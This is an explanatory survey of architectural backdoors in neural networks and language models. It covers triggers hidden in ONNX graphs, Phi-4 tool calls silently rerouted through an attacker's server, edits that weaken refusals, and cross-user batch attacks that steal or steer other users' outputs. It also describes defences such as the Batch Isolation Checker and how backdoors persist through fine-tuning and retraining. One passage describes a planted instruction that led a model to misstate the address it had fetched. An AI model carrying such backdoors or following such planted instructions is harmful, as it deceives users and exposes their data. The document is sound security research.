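The input checker does not check the order of the trigger tokens or the distance between them. If the trigger consists of the tokens "Shadow" and "Logic", a prompt that mentions a shadow cabinet on page 2 and a course called Logic on page 30 could activate the backdoor, although the word "ShadowLogic" never appears. Tokenization adds to the risk of accidental activation, because even an invented word may be split into common fragments.

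The chance that a text contains both tokens grows with its length. As a rough estimate, suppose each of the two tokens makes up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, and that they occur independently. A text of n tokens then has a (1 − 0.9999ⁿ)² chance of containing both, and a chance of about n/10,000² of containing them side by side in the right order.

| Length of text in tokens | Both tokens somewhere in the text | Both side by side, in order |
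|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Real words come in clusters, so the true figures would differ, but longer texts would still trigger the backdoor more often. The example model in ONNX Runtime's reference accepts up to 131,072 tokens, enough for a novel. A developer who tested the edited Phi-3 only with short questions would probably never see the forced sentence, but someone who used it to summarise long reports might see it within a day.

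Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, also used a test that ignores word order. They added nodes to the text classifiers BERT and DistilBERT that inject random noise when the input contains all the trigger tokens. The trigger words were "Mike", "Subsequently" and "are", chosen because readers are less likely to notice common words. On a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion, the edited BERT's accuracy was 92.6% without the trigger and 23.6% with it. Accuracy on ordinary film reviews did not fall either. Almost every review contains "are", so that word alone was presumably not enough to activate the backdoor.

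*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) used the word "image" as the trigger in models that answer questions about pictures. Users would type that word often, which suits an attacker who wants the model to fail for everyone but makes the backdoor hard to hide. For image generators, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that English speakers would rarely type by accident and that looks identical to the Latin "o".

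### Altered tool calls in Phi-4

Many language models can use tools, such as a program that fetches a web page or searches a database. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that another program reads and carries out. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, gives an example call that names the tool "get_weather" and the location "New York". The model writes the call one token at a time, like the rest of its output, so an edited graph can change a tool call just as it can change a sentence.

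HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) demonstrates a graph backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-4. When the model writes a web address inside a tool call, the added nodes insert the address of the attacker's server in front of it. The original address remains as a parameter, which the server uses to fetch the page the user asked for. The server keeps a record and sends the page back.

The backdoor's trigger is the model's own next token, combined with a stored condition showing that the model is inside a tool call, so the prompt needs no special word. This resembles the backdoor in the image classifier that labelled every German shepherd a Pomeranian, except that the condition spans many runs. The cache records whether a tool call is in progress, whether the insertion has begun, and which token to insert next.

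The attacker can learn which addresses the user's system contacts, when, and what comes back. Some addresses also give access to anyone who has them. Divyanshu cites temporary links to files in Amazon's storage service and the addresses that programs use to post messages in Slack. Encryption doesn't prevent the interception, because the altered address makes the user's program open its encrypted connection to the attacker's server. The server can also change the page before returning it.

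The published evidence is videos, screenshots and server logs from demonstrations, with no success rate over many calls. Divyanshu states that the technique works on every tool-calling model that contains a computational graph, but the demonstrated version works only on ONNX versions of Phi-4. To use it on another model, an attacker would have to adapt it to that model's token numbers and its way of marking tool calls. Changing a model's weights may also produce such calls. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed weights to make models produce text in the format of a tool call, but did not show that another program would carry out the call.

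### What the chat hides and a log reveals

A user who asks the edited Phi-4 for a page receives an answer based on the page's real contents. The backdoor is inactive while the model writes the answer, so it does not alter the wording. The answer names the original address, and the user gets no error message. According to Divyanshu, most applications do not show the arguments of a tool call, so users usually do not see the only text that was altered.

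Asking the model may not help either. In a second demonstration, the user told the model to state which address it had fetched. The attacker's server had added a hidden instruction to the returned page telling the model not to reveal the real address, and the model gave the original address instead. This part of the deception was an ordinary prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model reads. It did not need the graph edit, although here the altered call had given the attacker the opportunity.

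Records kept outside the model are more useful.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Chat as the user sees it | The original address and an ordinary answer |
| Tool calls with their arguments | The attacker's address, with the original one inside it |
| Outgoing network connections | A connection to the attacker's server |
| Log of the website that supplied the page | A request from the attacker's server |

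The edit acts before the token becomes text, so a log of tool calls contains only the altered address, and no correct version exists for comparison. A reviewer would have to compare the call with the user's request or with a list of servers the application is supposed to contact. A program that enforced such a list could block the request. The backdoor affects every tool call that contains a web address, so a developer could catch it by checking the network connections during a single test.

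The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent data leaks, and always let a person refuse a call. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2024), also recommends logging tool use for audits. These are recommendations, so an application can follow the protocol without doing any of them. Human approval is also weak protection when an agent makes hundreds of calls and the altered address still contains the expected website's name.

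### Weakening a model's refusals

A fixed sentence or web address limits the attacker to text prepared in advance. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used a trigger phrase to change the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The model still composed its own answers but became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They tested the method on prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests.

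| Model | Complied before the edit | Complied with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 70% |

The edit increased response time by 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds on a response of 400 milliseconds. A user would not notice the difference.

The attack success rate is below 100% because the later layers still process the altered data, as in the shared-path designs for image classifiers, and may produce a refusal. The output editor in the Phi-3 demonstration, by contrast, replaced the model's choice outright. The attacker gives up some reliability to get answers to questions they did not anticipate when editing the graph.

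Such a backdoor would be most useful against a model that someone else runs. A person with a copy of the model can already alter it, but a customer of a hosted service can usually only send it prompts. Anyone who knew the phrase could weaken the model's refusals, while other customers would still get the usual refusals. A checksum of the weights would not reveal the edit, which is why Schulz and colleagues recommend checking the graph as well.

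Both models are small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged whether an answer complied, which matters because a model can begin by agreeing and then write something useless. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning (further training on new data), but they consider it plausible, citing earlier work by HiddenLayer on a small image classifier.

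Briglia and colleagues tested a related kind of edit on two somewhat larger models that take both pictures and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The trigger made them refuse harmless requests. On 20,559 pairs of pictures and instructions, LLaVA refused 98.7% of the time and Qwen every time, while accuracy without the trigger did not change. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". That is a reasonable measure of refusal, but the high rates are little evidence of how often an edit could make these models give useful answers to harmful requests.

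## Can one user's trigger affect another user's request?

In the examples so far, a trigger changes the answer to the request that contains it. But servers often run several people's requests through the graph together. A serving program such as Nvidia's Triton collects waiting requests, stacks them as the rows of one array, runs the graph once, and returns each row of the output to the person who sent the matching request. This is called batched inference, and it saves time because the processor can load the weights once for the whole batch instead of once for each request.

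The toy payment classifier shows why sharing a run is normally harmless. If a batch contains the payments (2, 1) and (1, 2), the graph gives them scores of (4, 3) and (7, 4). Replacing the second payment with another customer's payment of (0, 0) changes the second row's scores to (0, 1), but the first row's scores are still (4, 3). The first row is unaffected because Gemm multiplies each row by the weights separately, Relu handles each number separately, and ArgMax compares only the scores within a row.

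The general form of this property is isolation. Let X and X′ be two batches of the same shape, and let f be the function that the graph computes. The graph isolates its rows if the following holds for every row i and every such pair of batches:

```
X[i] = X′[i]   implies   f(X)[i] = f(X′)[i]
```

A graph isolates requests from each other if the contents of one request's row cannot change the output of any other row. Security researchers call this property non-interference. For a language model, a row includes that request's share of the key-value cache. A well-formed graph can lack isolation, because ONNX has standard operators that find the largest number in a whole array or copy values from one row to another.

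### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models are designed so that requests in the same batch can affect each other. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router that decides which tokens each expert processes. In expert-choice routing, each expert processes only the tokens that the router scores highest for it across the whole batch, up to a fixed number, so one user's tokens can displace another's. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in a toy setting that an attacker could use this competition to alter the output of other people's requests.

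Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used the same competition to read a victim's prompt. The attacker fills an expert until one place remains, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the router gives the two tokens the same score and the one that comes first in the batch takes the place; otherwise the scores differ and the order doesn't matter. The attacker sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and a matching change in the attacker's own output confirms the guess.

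The method recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, letter by letter, with about 100 queries to the target model per letter, but the conditions were very favourable. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of the Mixtral model, switched it to expert-choice routing, rounded some internal values so that ties would occur, and limited the guesses to 27 characters. The attacker also needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the victim's message in every batch, capabilities that the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

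### Get, Set and Steer

An attacker who can edit the graph can add a few nodes that copy one row of a batch into another. Küchler, Petrov, Grobler and Shumailov built such backdoors in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, which the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning accepted. Their attacker changes the model before it is deployed on a correctly working server, then uses the service as an ordinary customer and sends a request that contains the trigger.

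Three such attacks have been described. Get copies the victim's output into the attacker's row, and Set copies the attacker's output into the victim's row. Steer adds a fixed vector to the victim's data inside the model, which pushes the answer in a direction the attacker chose.

This example uses a batch of two rows and three classes. The attacker's scores are (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) and the victim's are (0.4, 1.2, 6.0). For simplicity, Steer here adds (7, 0, 0) directly to the victim's scores.

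| Attack | Attacker's row | Victim's row |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.0, 5.1, 0.3): second class | (0.4, 1.2, 6.0): third class |
| Get | (0.4, 1.2, 6.0): third class | (0.4, 1.2, 6.0): third class |
| Set | (2.0, 5.1, 0.3): second class | (2.0, 5.1, 0.3): second class |
| Steer | (2.0, 5.1, 0.3): second class | (7.4, 1.2, 6.0): first class |

Get uses the same gate as the earlier single-user examples, (1 − t)·z + t·z*, but z* is now another user's row instead of scores the attacker prepared. Get leaves the victim's row unchanged, so the victim sees nothing unusual. Set is easier to notice because the victim receives an answer to somebody else's question.

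In a language model, the detector adds up a few numbers that the first layer stores in the key-value cache for the opening tokens of the attacker's request. It compares the sum with a constant that corresponds to a trigger phrase such as "@@get". The cache keeps the backdoor active for the whole answer. Get and Set together add 19 operators to the more than 4,000 in Google's Gemma-2B, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

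On each run, Get copies the scores for one token. If the server always picks the highest-scoring token, the attacker receives the victim's answer word for word from the moment the two requests start sharing a batch. If the server picks at random among likely tokens, the attacker's copy may diverge from what the victim sees.

Get and Set move only outputs, after the model has processed the victim's prompt, so neither reveals the prompt itself. Küchler and colleagues recover it by using Steer to make the model repeat the user's question before answering. The repetition would appear in the victim's answer, so the attacker would presumably also need a copying step like Get to read it.

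### How reliable the attacks are

Küchler's team did not run experiments on Get and Set, reasoning that both succeed by definition. Once the trigger fires, the graph copies a row as reliably as it performs any other operation. In a running service, success also depends on who shares the batch. The published example of Get assumes that the attacker is in the first row and the victim in the second. If a server places requests at random in batches of eight, the attacker lands in the first row once in eight attempts on average. Twenty independent attempts would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once, but the attacker could not choose whose answer came back.

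The researchers accept that this makes it hard to target a particular person. They think an attacker is more likely to eavesdrop on strangers, or steer their answers as part of a phishing campaign. They also suggest that such a graph might defeat systems that run models inside secure hardware to keep several parties' data separate, since the hardware would execute the copying along with the rest of the model.

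Steer is less certain to work than the other two because later layers still process the altered data. To find the right change, the team paired 100 random texts from the web with the output they wanted, then trained one or two layers on these pairs while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They stored the difference between the old and new weights as a constant in the graph. The backdoor applies this difference only when the trigger is present, and the original weights do not change.

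The experiment covered seven choices of layers in each of three models, with 100 test samples. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven choices, with the unedited model's rate in brackets.

| What the model should write | Gemma-2B-IT | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your question is", then the prompt | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| A request for context, then the prompt | 59–93% (8%) | 86–99% (6%) | 63–95% (5%) |
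| A refusal that begins "Sorry" | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
| A threat to report the user | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

The highest figures matter most, because an attacker can try every layer and keep the best. These figures are slightly too high if the same 100 samples were used to choose the layer and to measure it, and a perfect score on 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of about 97%. The measure of refusal is also crude, because it counts any answer containing the word "sorry", which the unedited Qwen model used in 29% of its answers.

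Some of the results would alarm a real customer. In one example, a user told the steered Gemma that their stomach hurt, and it replied that it had to report them to the security team for inappropriate language. Gemma and the two models used in the refusal tests, Phi-3 and Llama, are all small.

### Proving that rows stay separate

The same paper offers a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which examines an ONNX graph before deployment. The checker follows labels through the graph instead of looking for suspicious nodes. Numbers from the first user's row get label 1, those from the second user's row get label 2, and so on. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.

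The checker then goes through the graph operator by operator and works out which users could have influenced each result. Relu leaves labels unchanged, addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds, and matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that contribute to each result. Operators that move data also move the labels. At the end, each number in an output row must have only that row's label.

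A batch may contain many users, and storing every label for each of millions of numbers would be slow, so the checker keeps only the smallest and largest label for each number. The number depends on one user if these two labels are equal, and on at least two if they differ. Neutral values start with a smallest label of +∞ and a largest of −∞, so combining one with a value labelled 1 gives min(∞, 1) = 1 and max(−∞, 1) = 1.

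For the toy Get attack, with the attacker as user 1 and the victim as user 2, the labels are as follows.

| Value | Smallest label | Largest label |
|---|---|---|
| Constant that the detector compares against | +∞ | −∞ |
| Attacker's original scores | 1 | 1 |
| Victim's scores | 2 | 2 |
| Detector's output t | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker's scores after the gate | 1 | 2 |

The checker rejects this graph because the last row contains two different labels. The gate could select the victim's row for some value of t, and that possibility is enough to reject the graph without identifying or activating the trigger. Random values carry a separate mark. If a random number decides which data an operator copies, the checker has to account for every possible choice.

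Labels never disappear once they have combined, so the method can reject harmless graphs. A graph that added 0 × (victim's scores) to the attacker's scores would leave every answer unchanged, but the method would reject it because the result would still have labels 1 and 2. Although acceptance proves isolation, a rejected graph needs closer inspection to establish whether one user's request can affect another's.

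The proof covers only isolation between users. HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor reads one user's picture and changes only that user's answer, so its output would have one label and the checker would accept it. Küchler and colleagues' proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, that the server returns each row to the right person and keeps the cached data apart, and that a request's position in the batch reveals nothing about its contents. It does not cover timing leaks.

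Each proof also covers only one set of input dimensions. A graph can behave differently for a batch of eight than for a batch of four, so the team recommends checking every size a service will use. The checker cannot handle graphs in which the data determines the shape of later arrays. It also cannot reach a verdict if it lacks a rule for any operator in the graph. A cautious company would treat an undecided model like a rejected one and run its requests one at a time until someone supplies the missing rule.

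### The 269 files that leak by accident

The team ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 repositories in the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors. A company would need to run the check only once for each version it deploys.

| Verdict | Files |
|---|---|
| Isolation proved | 361 |
| Leakage between rows | 269 |
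| Neither | 1,050 |

The paper's abstract reports "over 200" leaking models, and its results give the exact count as 269, or 16% of the files. Some repositories contain several versions of the same model, so the number of distinct models may be lower. Another 1,050 files received no verdict. This could happen at several stages, for instance if the team could not determine all of a file's array sizes or if the file contained an operator without a rule.

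As far as the scan shows, nobody had tampered with the 269 files. The team traced the leaks to DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard operator that converts ordinary numbers to 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. An 8-bit number has only 256 levels, so the operator has to set the spacing between them. According to ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* page, it does this by dividing the range of the whole array, extended if necessary to include 0, by 255. If the array is a batch, the spacing depends on every user's data.

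Suppose one user's row contains the values 0.40 and 0.41, the smallest value in the batch is 0, and the largest is in another user's row.

| Largest value in the batch | Distance between levels | 0.40 becomes | 0.41 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 | Level 102, or 0.400 | Level 105, or 0.412 |
| 10 | 10/255 ≈ 0.0392 | Level 10, or 0.392 | Level 10, or 0.392 |

The first user sent the same data in both batches, but different values reach the next operator, which violates isolation. In the second batch the two values have become equal, so later nodes cannot recover which was larger. If they were the scores of two classes, the other user's data could determine which class the model predicts.

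Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues exploited this leak in *Quantamination* (2026), a year after Küchler's team thought it might be difficult to exploit. Their attacker shares a batch with the victim and records small changes in the probability the model gives to the attacker's own next token. The attacker then runs a private copy of the model, tries each token in the vocabulary as the victim's token, and looks for the one that reproduces those changes. Repeating this for each token recovers the victim's text, and between 99.6% and 100% of the recovered tokens were correct.

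Those results come from batches of two, with an attacker who knows which model the service runs. In a batch of eight, the attacker could send seven identical requests to recreate the two-row case, but this would fail whenever another customer's request took one of those seven places. Differences in hardware and software would also make the changes harder to match. The attack is still more practical than the one on mixture-of-experts models, because it doesn't need unusual routing or control over the batch order.

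Foerster and colleagues list affected settings in four widely used programs. vLLM's on-the-fly 8-bit floating-point mode and the dynamic quantisation functions of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch use a single scale for the whole batch by default, and SGLang offers this as an option. Computing a separate scale for each token or fixing the scale in advance removes the leak. Per-token scales can also be faster on modern graphics processors.

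These findings make a deliberate attack harder to recognise. Someone who converts a model for others could choose a scale that covers the whole batch, and the file would look just like the 269 that leak by accident. The checker would reject it, but a reviewer could not tell from the graph whether the leak was deliberate.

### Leaks that the graph does not show

One user can affect another even when the checker accepts the graph, because the checker's proof assumes fixed input dimensions and faithful execution. The dimensions can depend on the length of other users' texts. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the server usually pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. If the blanks come first, a text of 5 tokens occupies positions 3 to 7 (counting from 0) when the longest text has 8 tokens, and positions 7 to 11 when the longest has 12. A model that numbers its tokens by these positions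 then receives a different input for the same text.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured the effect in text classifiers they had trained. In the two GPT-2 designs, which put the padding first, changing the padding length altered the predicted label in about one comparison out of five. It altered no labels in the BERT designs, which put the padding last. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. Küchler's definition of isolation does not cover this case, because it compares batches of the same shape and treats shapes as public.

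Isolation can also fail because of how a runtime carries out an operator. The graph may show only a matrix multiplication while the runtime computes it with Strassen's method, a fast way to multiply large matrices. This method adds blocks of numbers together before multiplying and subtracts the surplus afterwards. In exact arithmetic the surplus cancels out, but rounding can leave a trace of it. With three significant digits, for instance, 0.34 + 50.0 becomes 50.3, and subtracting 50.0 leaves 0.3 instead of 0.34. If the 50.0 came from another user, that user has changed the result.

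*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this effect with 8-bit numbers by giving two language models 164 questions and changing only the text of a second request in the same batch. Depending on the model and the version of the method, the answer to the first request changed for 25.6% to 51.8% of the questions, and switched between right and wrong for 4.3% to 9.8%. The researchers also added Strassen's method to the serving program SGLang, where changing the second request altered the first request's probabilities in all 112 comparisons for each model. With SGLang's own 8-bit multiplication, the probabilities did not change.

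## Does the edit survive fine-tuning and retraining?

People who download a model often train it further before they use it. Fine-tuning starts from the weights in the file. Retraining from scratch keeps the architecture but starts from random weights. Whether a backdoor survives depends on whether it is in the weights or the graph, and on which of the two the user keeps.

| What the user does | Weight backdoor | Graph backdoor |
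|---|---|---|
| Runs the file as it is | Works | Works |
| Fine-tunes the weights | Tends to fade | Survives if it does not depend on trained weights |
| Retrains the same architecture from scratch | Disappears | Survives if it does not depend on trained weights |
| Loads only the weights into trusted code | Works | Disappears |

The two middle rows assume that the user trains the edited graph. An attacker who edits only the finished ONNX file does not affect someone who fine-tunes the developer's original PyTorch version. To reach models that other people will train, the attacker has to edit the code that defines the architecture. Exporting the trained model then copies the edit into the ONNX file.

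Langford and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to use a private road without being identified. The driver publishes a number-plate reader whose architecture makes it report a wrong number when a certain sticker is next to the plate. The road's operator downloads the model and fine-tunes it on local pictures, but the sticker still makes it report a wrong number.

### What training can and cannot change

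Training compares the model's answer with the correct one, works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, changing only the values that the training program treats as adjustable.

A backdoor stored in a network's weights tends to decay when the network is trained further on clean data. The weights used to recognise the trigger also help to process ordinary inputs, so training changes them. Because clean data contain no trigger, training neither penalises the backdoor directly nor corrects changes that weaken it.

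In the three-class gate, (1 − t)·z + t·z*, training changes the model's own scores, z. If the trigger signal t comes from fixed operations and the attacker's scores z* are a fixed constant, the triggered answer stays the same.

| Stage | Model's own scores z | Output when t = 0 | Output when t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) | Second class | (6.0, 1.0, 0.5): first class |
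| After fine-tuning | (1.4, 6.2, 0.1) | Second class | (6.0, 1.0, 0.5): first class |
| After retraining from scratch | (0.2, 4.4, 1.1) | Second class | (6.0, 1.0, 0.5): first class |

Training would not repair this even if the user included triggered pictures with the right labels. When t is 1, the gate multiplies z by 0, so changing the weights cannot affect the output or reduce the error.

Many graph backdoors depend partly on trained weights, and these are less durable. DeepPayload's detector is a small trained network, so resetting all the parameters in the file would destroy it. The edits that weakened refusals in Phi-3 and Llama altered the data halfway through the model, and fine-tuning the later layers could change the effect. HiddenLayer's German shepherd swap works as intended only if the German shepherd class is in the expected position. If a user fine-tunes the model to sort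 car parts, the swap would apply to whichever parts now occupy the two swapped positions.

### The checkerboard backdoor

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built the first architectural backdoor in AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet's convolutional layers detect local patterns, a pooling layer shrinks the result to a 6 by 6 grid, and fully connected layers turn the grid into scores. The edit adds an edge that carries the original image straight to the pooling layer, where a detector processes it and adds its output to the grid.

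The detector has to read the original picture because the attacker can't predict what the convolutional layers will produce after retraining. A filter that responds to vertical edges in one training run may respond to something else in the next, even on the same data.

Their first detector looked for a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. It scales each colour value x to lie between −1 (black) and 1 (white) and computes (eˣ − 1)^α, with α = 10:

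- White (x = 1) gives (e − 1)¹⁰, or about 224.
- Grey (x = 0) gives 0.
- Black (x = −1) gives (1/e − 1)¹⁰, or about 0.01.

The tenth power separates white from other colours, since a light grey of x = 0.5 gives only about 0.013. The detector then replaces each value with the smallest in the surrounding 3 by 3 region, so a single non-white pixel suppresses the signal. Finally, it takes the largest of the three colour channels. By this arithmetic, a pure red square would activate the detector as strongly as a white one, because its red channel is also at the maximum.

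White patches are common in photographs, so the researchers switched to a checkerboard. The new detector multiplies its averages for bright and dark pixels, so it needs both in the same region. The figures below use the same settings for both detectors and take the tenth power before averaging.

| 3 by 3 region | White-square detector | Checkerboard detector |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 224 | 2.3 |
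| All grey | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard, five white and four black | 0.01 | About 12,400 |
| Straight edge, six white and three black | 0.01 | About 11,200 |

In the last row, a plain edge between pure white and pure black activates the detector almost as strongly as the trigger does, so black lettering on a white page would probably activate it by mistake. Ordinary photographs are safer because few have pure white pixels next to pure black ones. A checkerboard of x = 0.8 and x = −0.8, or roughly 230 and 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, gives only about 14.

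### What the checkerboard survived

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their design with two weight backdoors on CIFAR-10. One, BadNets, poisons the training data, and the other edits the trained weights by hand. They trained 50 models for each attack and kept the best one, as an attacker could.

| Model | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% |
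| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Checkerboard architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would achieve 10% accuracy. If the user runs the model as it is, the architectural backdoor therefore has no advantage over BadNets, and it lowers ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point more.

The checkerboard's advantage appears after fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on 19,829 pictures of German traffic signs, then fine-tuned them on a smaller Belgian set of 3,158, using ten classes that matched in the two countries. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one epoch (a single pass through the training data), and BadNets faded gradually over the 20 epochs shown. The checkerboard kept working throughout.

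The edit's effect on accuracy jumped from time to time during fine-tuning. When the trigger is present, the large added value swamps the rest of the data, and the model gives every picture the same label. Accuracy is then the share of test pictures for which that label is correct, so it changes whenever fine-tuning shifts the model to a different label.

The team also tested whether the backdoors survived retraining from scratch on a different task. They trained backdoored VGG-11 models on CIFAR-10, reset all the weights, and retrained the models to recognise 12 celebrities in the IMDB-Wiki face dataset, repeating the experiment 50 times. After retraining, the trigger affected models with either of the two kinds of weight backdoor no more than it affected an untampered model. In models with the architectural backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy by a factor of roughly eight to ten, to the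 level of chance. In the published example, the model labelled every face with a checkerboard in the corner as Will Smith.

This is strong evidence that the design survives retraining, because the defender changed the weights, the data and the task. But it covers only small pictures and older, fairly simple networks. The backdoor also made the model noticeably worse on faces. For one ordinary photograph, the unedited model gave its answer a probability of 91%, and the backdoored model only 37%.

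### How a network learns to cancel a detector

Besides making the edit easier to notice, the detector's false signals can lead training to cancel it out. Suppose a value inside the network should be 1 for a certain picture, but the detector wrongly adds 0.5. The total of 1.5 causes an error, so training pushes the earlier layers to produce 0.5 instead. If this happens with enough pictures, the earlier layers learn to add roughly the negative of the detector's output, which cancels it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that some of their designs failed in this way.

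They drew up three requirements for an architectural backdoor:

- **A direct path.** The detector must read the input itself and send its signal to the output, or close to it, by a route that training cannot block. The 2022 preprint insisted on a path with no trainable parameters at all. The version published in 2023 relaxes this, because the checkerboard's own signal passes through trainable fully connected layers. That is acceptable if the detector rarely fires during training.
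- **A detector without trained weights.** Otherwise retraining would erase the test for the trigger.
- **Asymmetry, if the attacker wants a particular answer.** Before training, the fully connected layers treat all classes alike, so a signal that enters ahead of them cannot favour "frog" over "car". The attacker has to treat one class differently in the graph.

The preprint concluded that the checkerboard design could not force a chosen class. For the published version, the team tried adding the signal to a single output score, and after retraining this forced whichever class they chose every time. They kept the untargeted design as their main example because the targeted design's unusual output layer is much easier to see.

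### Backdoors that work with any weights

Langford and colleagues removed most of the checkerboard's limitations with their exact logic-circuit detectors, which can test for any pattern. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, one of their designs had 81.4% accuracy without the trigger, the same as the model with no backdoor, and 10.0% with it.

They also give a mathematical argument that retraining cannot remove such a backdoor. Let f(x) be the ordinary network's scores for an input x, and let d(x) be a detector that outputs the value v when the trigger is present. The attacker sharpens the detector and multiplies the scores by what is left over:

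```
d*(x) = (1 − Relu(d(x) − v))^α × (1 − Relu(v − d(x)))^α
f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d*(x))
```

With v = 1 and α = 10, if d(x) is 1, both brackets equal 1, so d*(x) = 1 and all the scores become 0. If d(x) is 0, the second bracket is 0, so d*(x) = 0 and the scores don't change. If d(x) is 0.5, d*(x) is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, which changes the scores by about 0.1%. This holds for any f, and so for any weights that training might produce.

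For the formula to work, the attacker has to keep the detector's output within a limited range, for example between 0 and 1, as a logic circuit does. If d(x) differed from v by more than 2, a bracket would fall below −1, and its tenth power would be greater than 1. The argument also assumes that no trainable layer comes before the detector or after the multiplication.

Constants stored in the detector could be another weak point, because training might alter them. An attacker who distributes an architecture does not control which values the user's program treats as adjustable. Some of Langford's designs avoid this problem by computing their constants from the input when the model runs. For example, x − x is 0 for any x. The sigmoid function, a standard operator in neural networks, turns 0 into 0.5, and adding two of these gives 1.

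Experiments support this argument. Langford and colleagues trained the models with the backdoor already in the architecture, as a user who had thrown away the original weights would, and all twelve designs had 100% success rates. They also trained models with and without the backdoor from the same random starting point. The final weights were identical to the last bit, because the detector never fired on the training pictures and so had no influence on training.

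When a detector gave faint signals on ordinary pictures, training produced different weights, but accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original. A user would be unlikely to notice the difference without a clean copy of the same model for comparison.

The taxonomy behind the twelve designs also generalises the requirement to read the original picture. According to Langford and colleagues, a detector can use any data whose meaning the attacker knows without knowing the weights. This includes the input, the output of a layer that the user keeps frozen during training, and the final scores, because the user's labels determine their meaning. One of their examples reads only the final scores and responds to features that the first three classes share.

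This also suggests a way to disrupt a backdoor that the user can't find. Langford and colleagues place a small trainable layer before the model and another after it, which they call a weight sandbox. The first layer might mix the colour channels, so that a pure red pixel reaches the detector as a duller shade and fails the test. The backdoor is still in the graph, but the attacker no longer knows which input would activate it. The researchers report a small loss of performance and describe the protection as partial. Its strength would depend on how much training changes the new layers, since a layer that passed the picture on almost unchanged would offer little protection.

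In their survey, Childress and colleagues give a different persistence figure for the attack by Langford's team: a 96.2% success rate after retraining on ImageNet, compared with less than 2% for BadNets. The February 2024 version of the team's paper instead reports 100%, on CIFAR-10. The 96.2% figure could come from the later version, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, but it needs checking there. Childress and colleagues also say that HiddenLayer's ShadowLogic survived full retraining on ImageNet. However, in its own persistence test, published a month after the survey, HiddenLayer used a much smaller model and only fine-tuned it.

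### HiddenLayer's test of fine-tuning and conversion

In August 2025, HiddenLayer published *Persistent Backdoors*, which compares a graph backdoor with a weight backdoor in the same model, the small camera classifier mentioned earlier. It has five trainable layers and answers either "person" or "not person". A red square in the top left corner of the image makes it answer "not person". HiddenLayer asked ChatGPT to add this behaviour to the PyTorch code, and ChatGPT produced a working version.

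To make the weight backdoor, the company added the red square to 30% of the pictures of people, labelled those pictures "not person", and fine-tuned the clean model on the altered data. It then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data, as a customer might.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | "Not person" when the red square is present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 76.77% | 36.16% |
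| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

After fine-tuning, the weight backdoor had no measurable effect. The table shows that the backdoored model then answered "not person" for 35.68% of the marked pictures, compared with 36.16% for the clean model, which has no backdoor. HiddenLayer draws a weaker conclusion, writing that the backdoor lost more than half of its effectiveness and that longer training would weaken it further.

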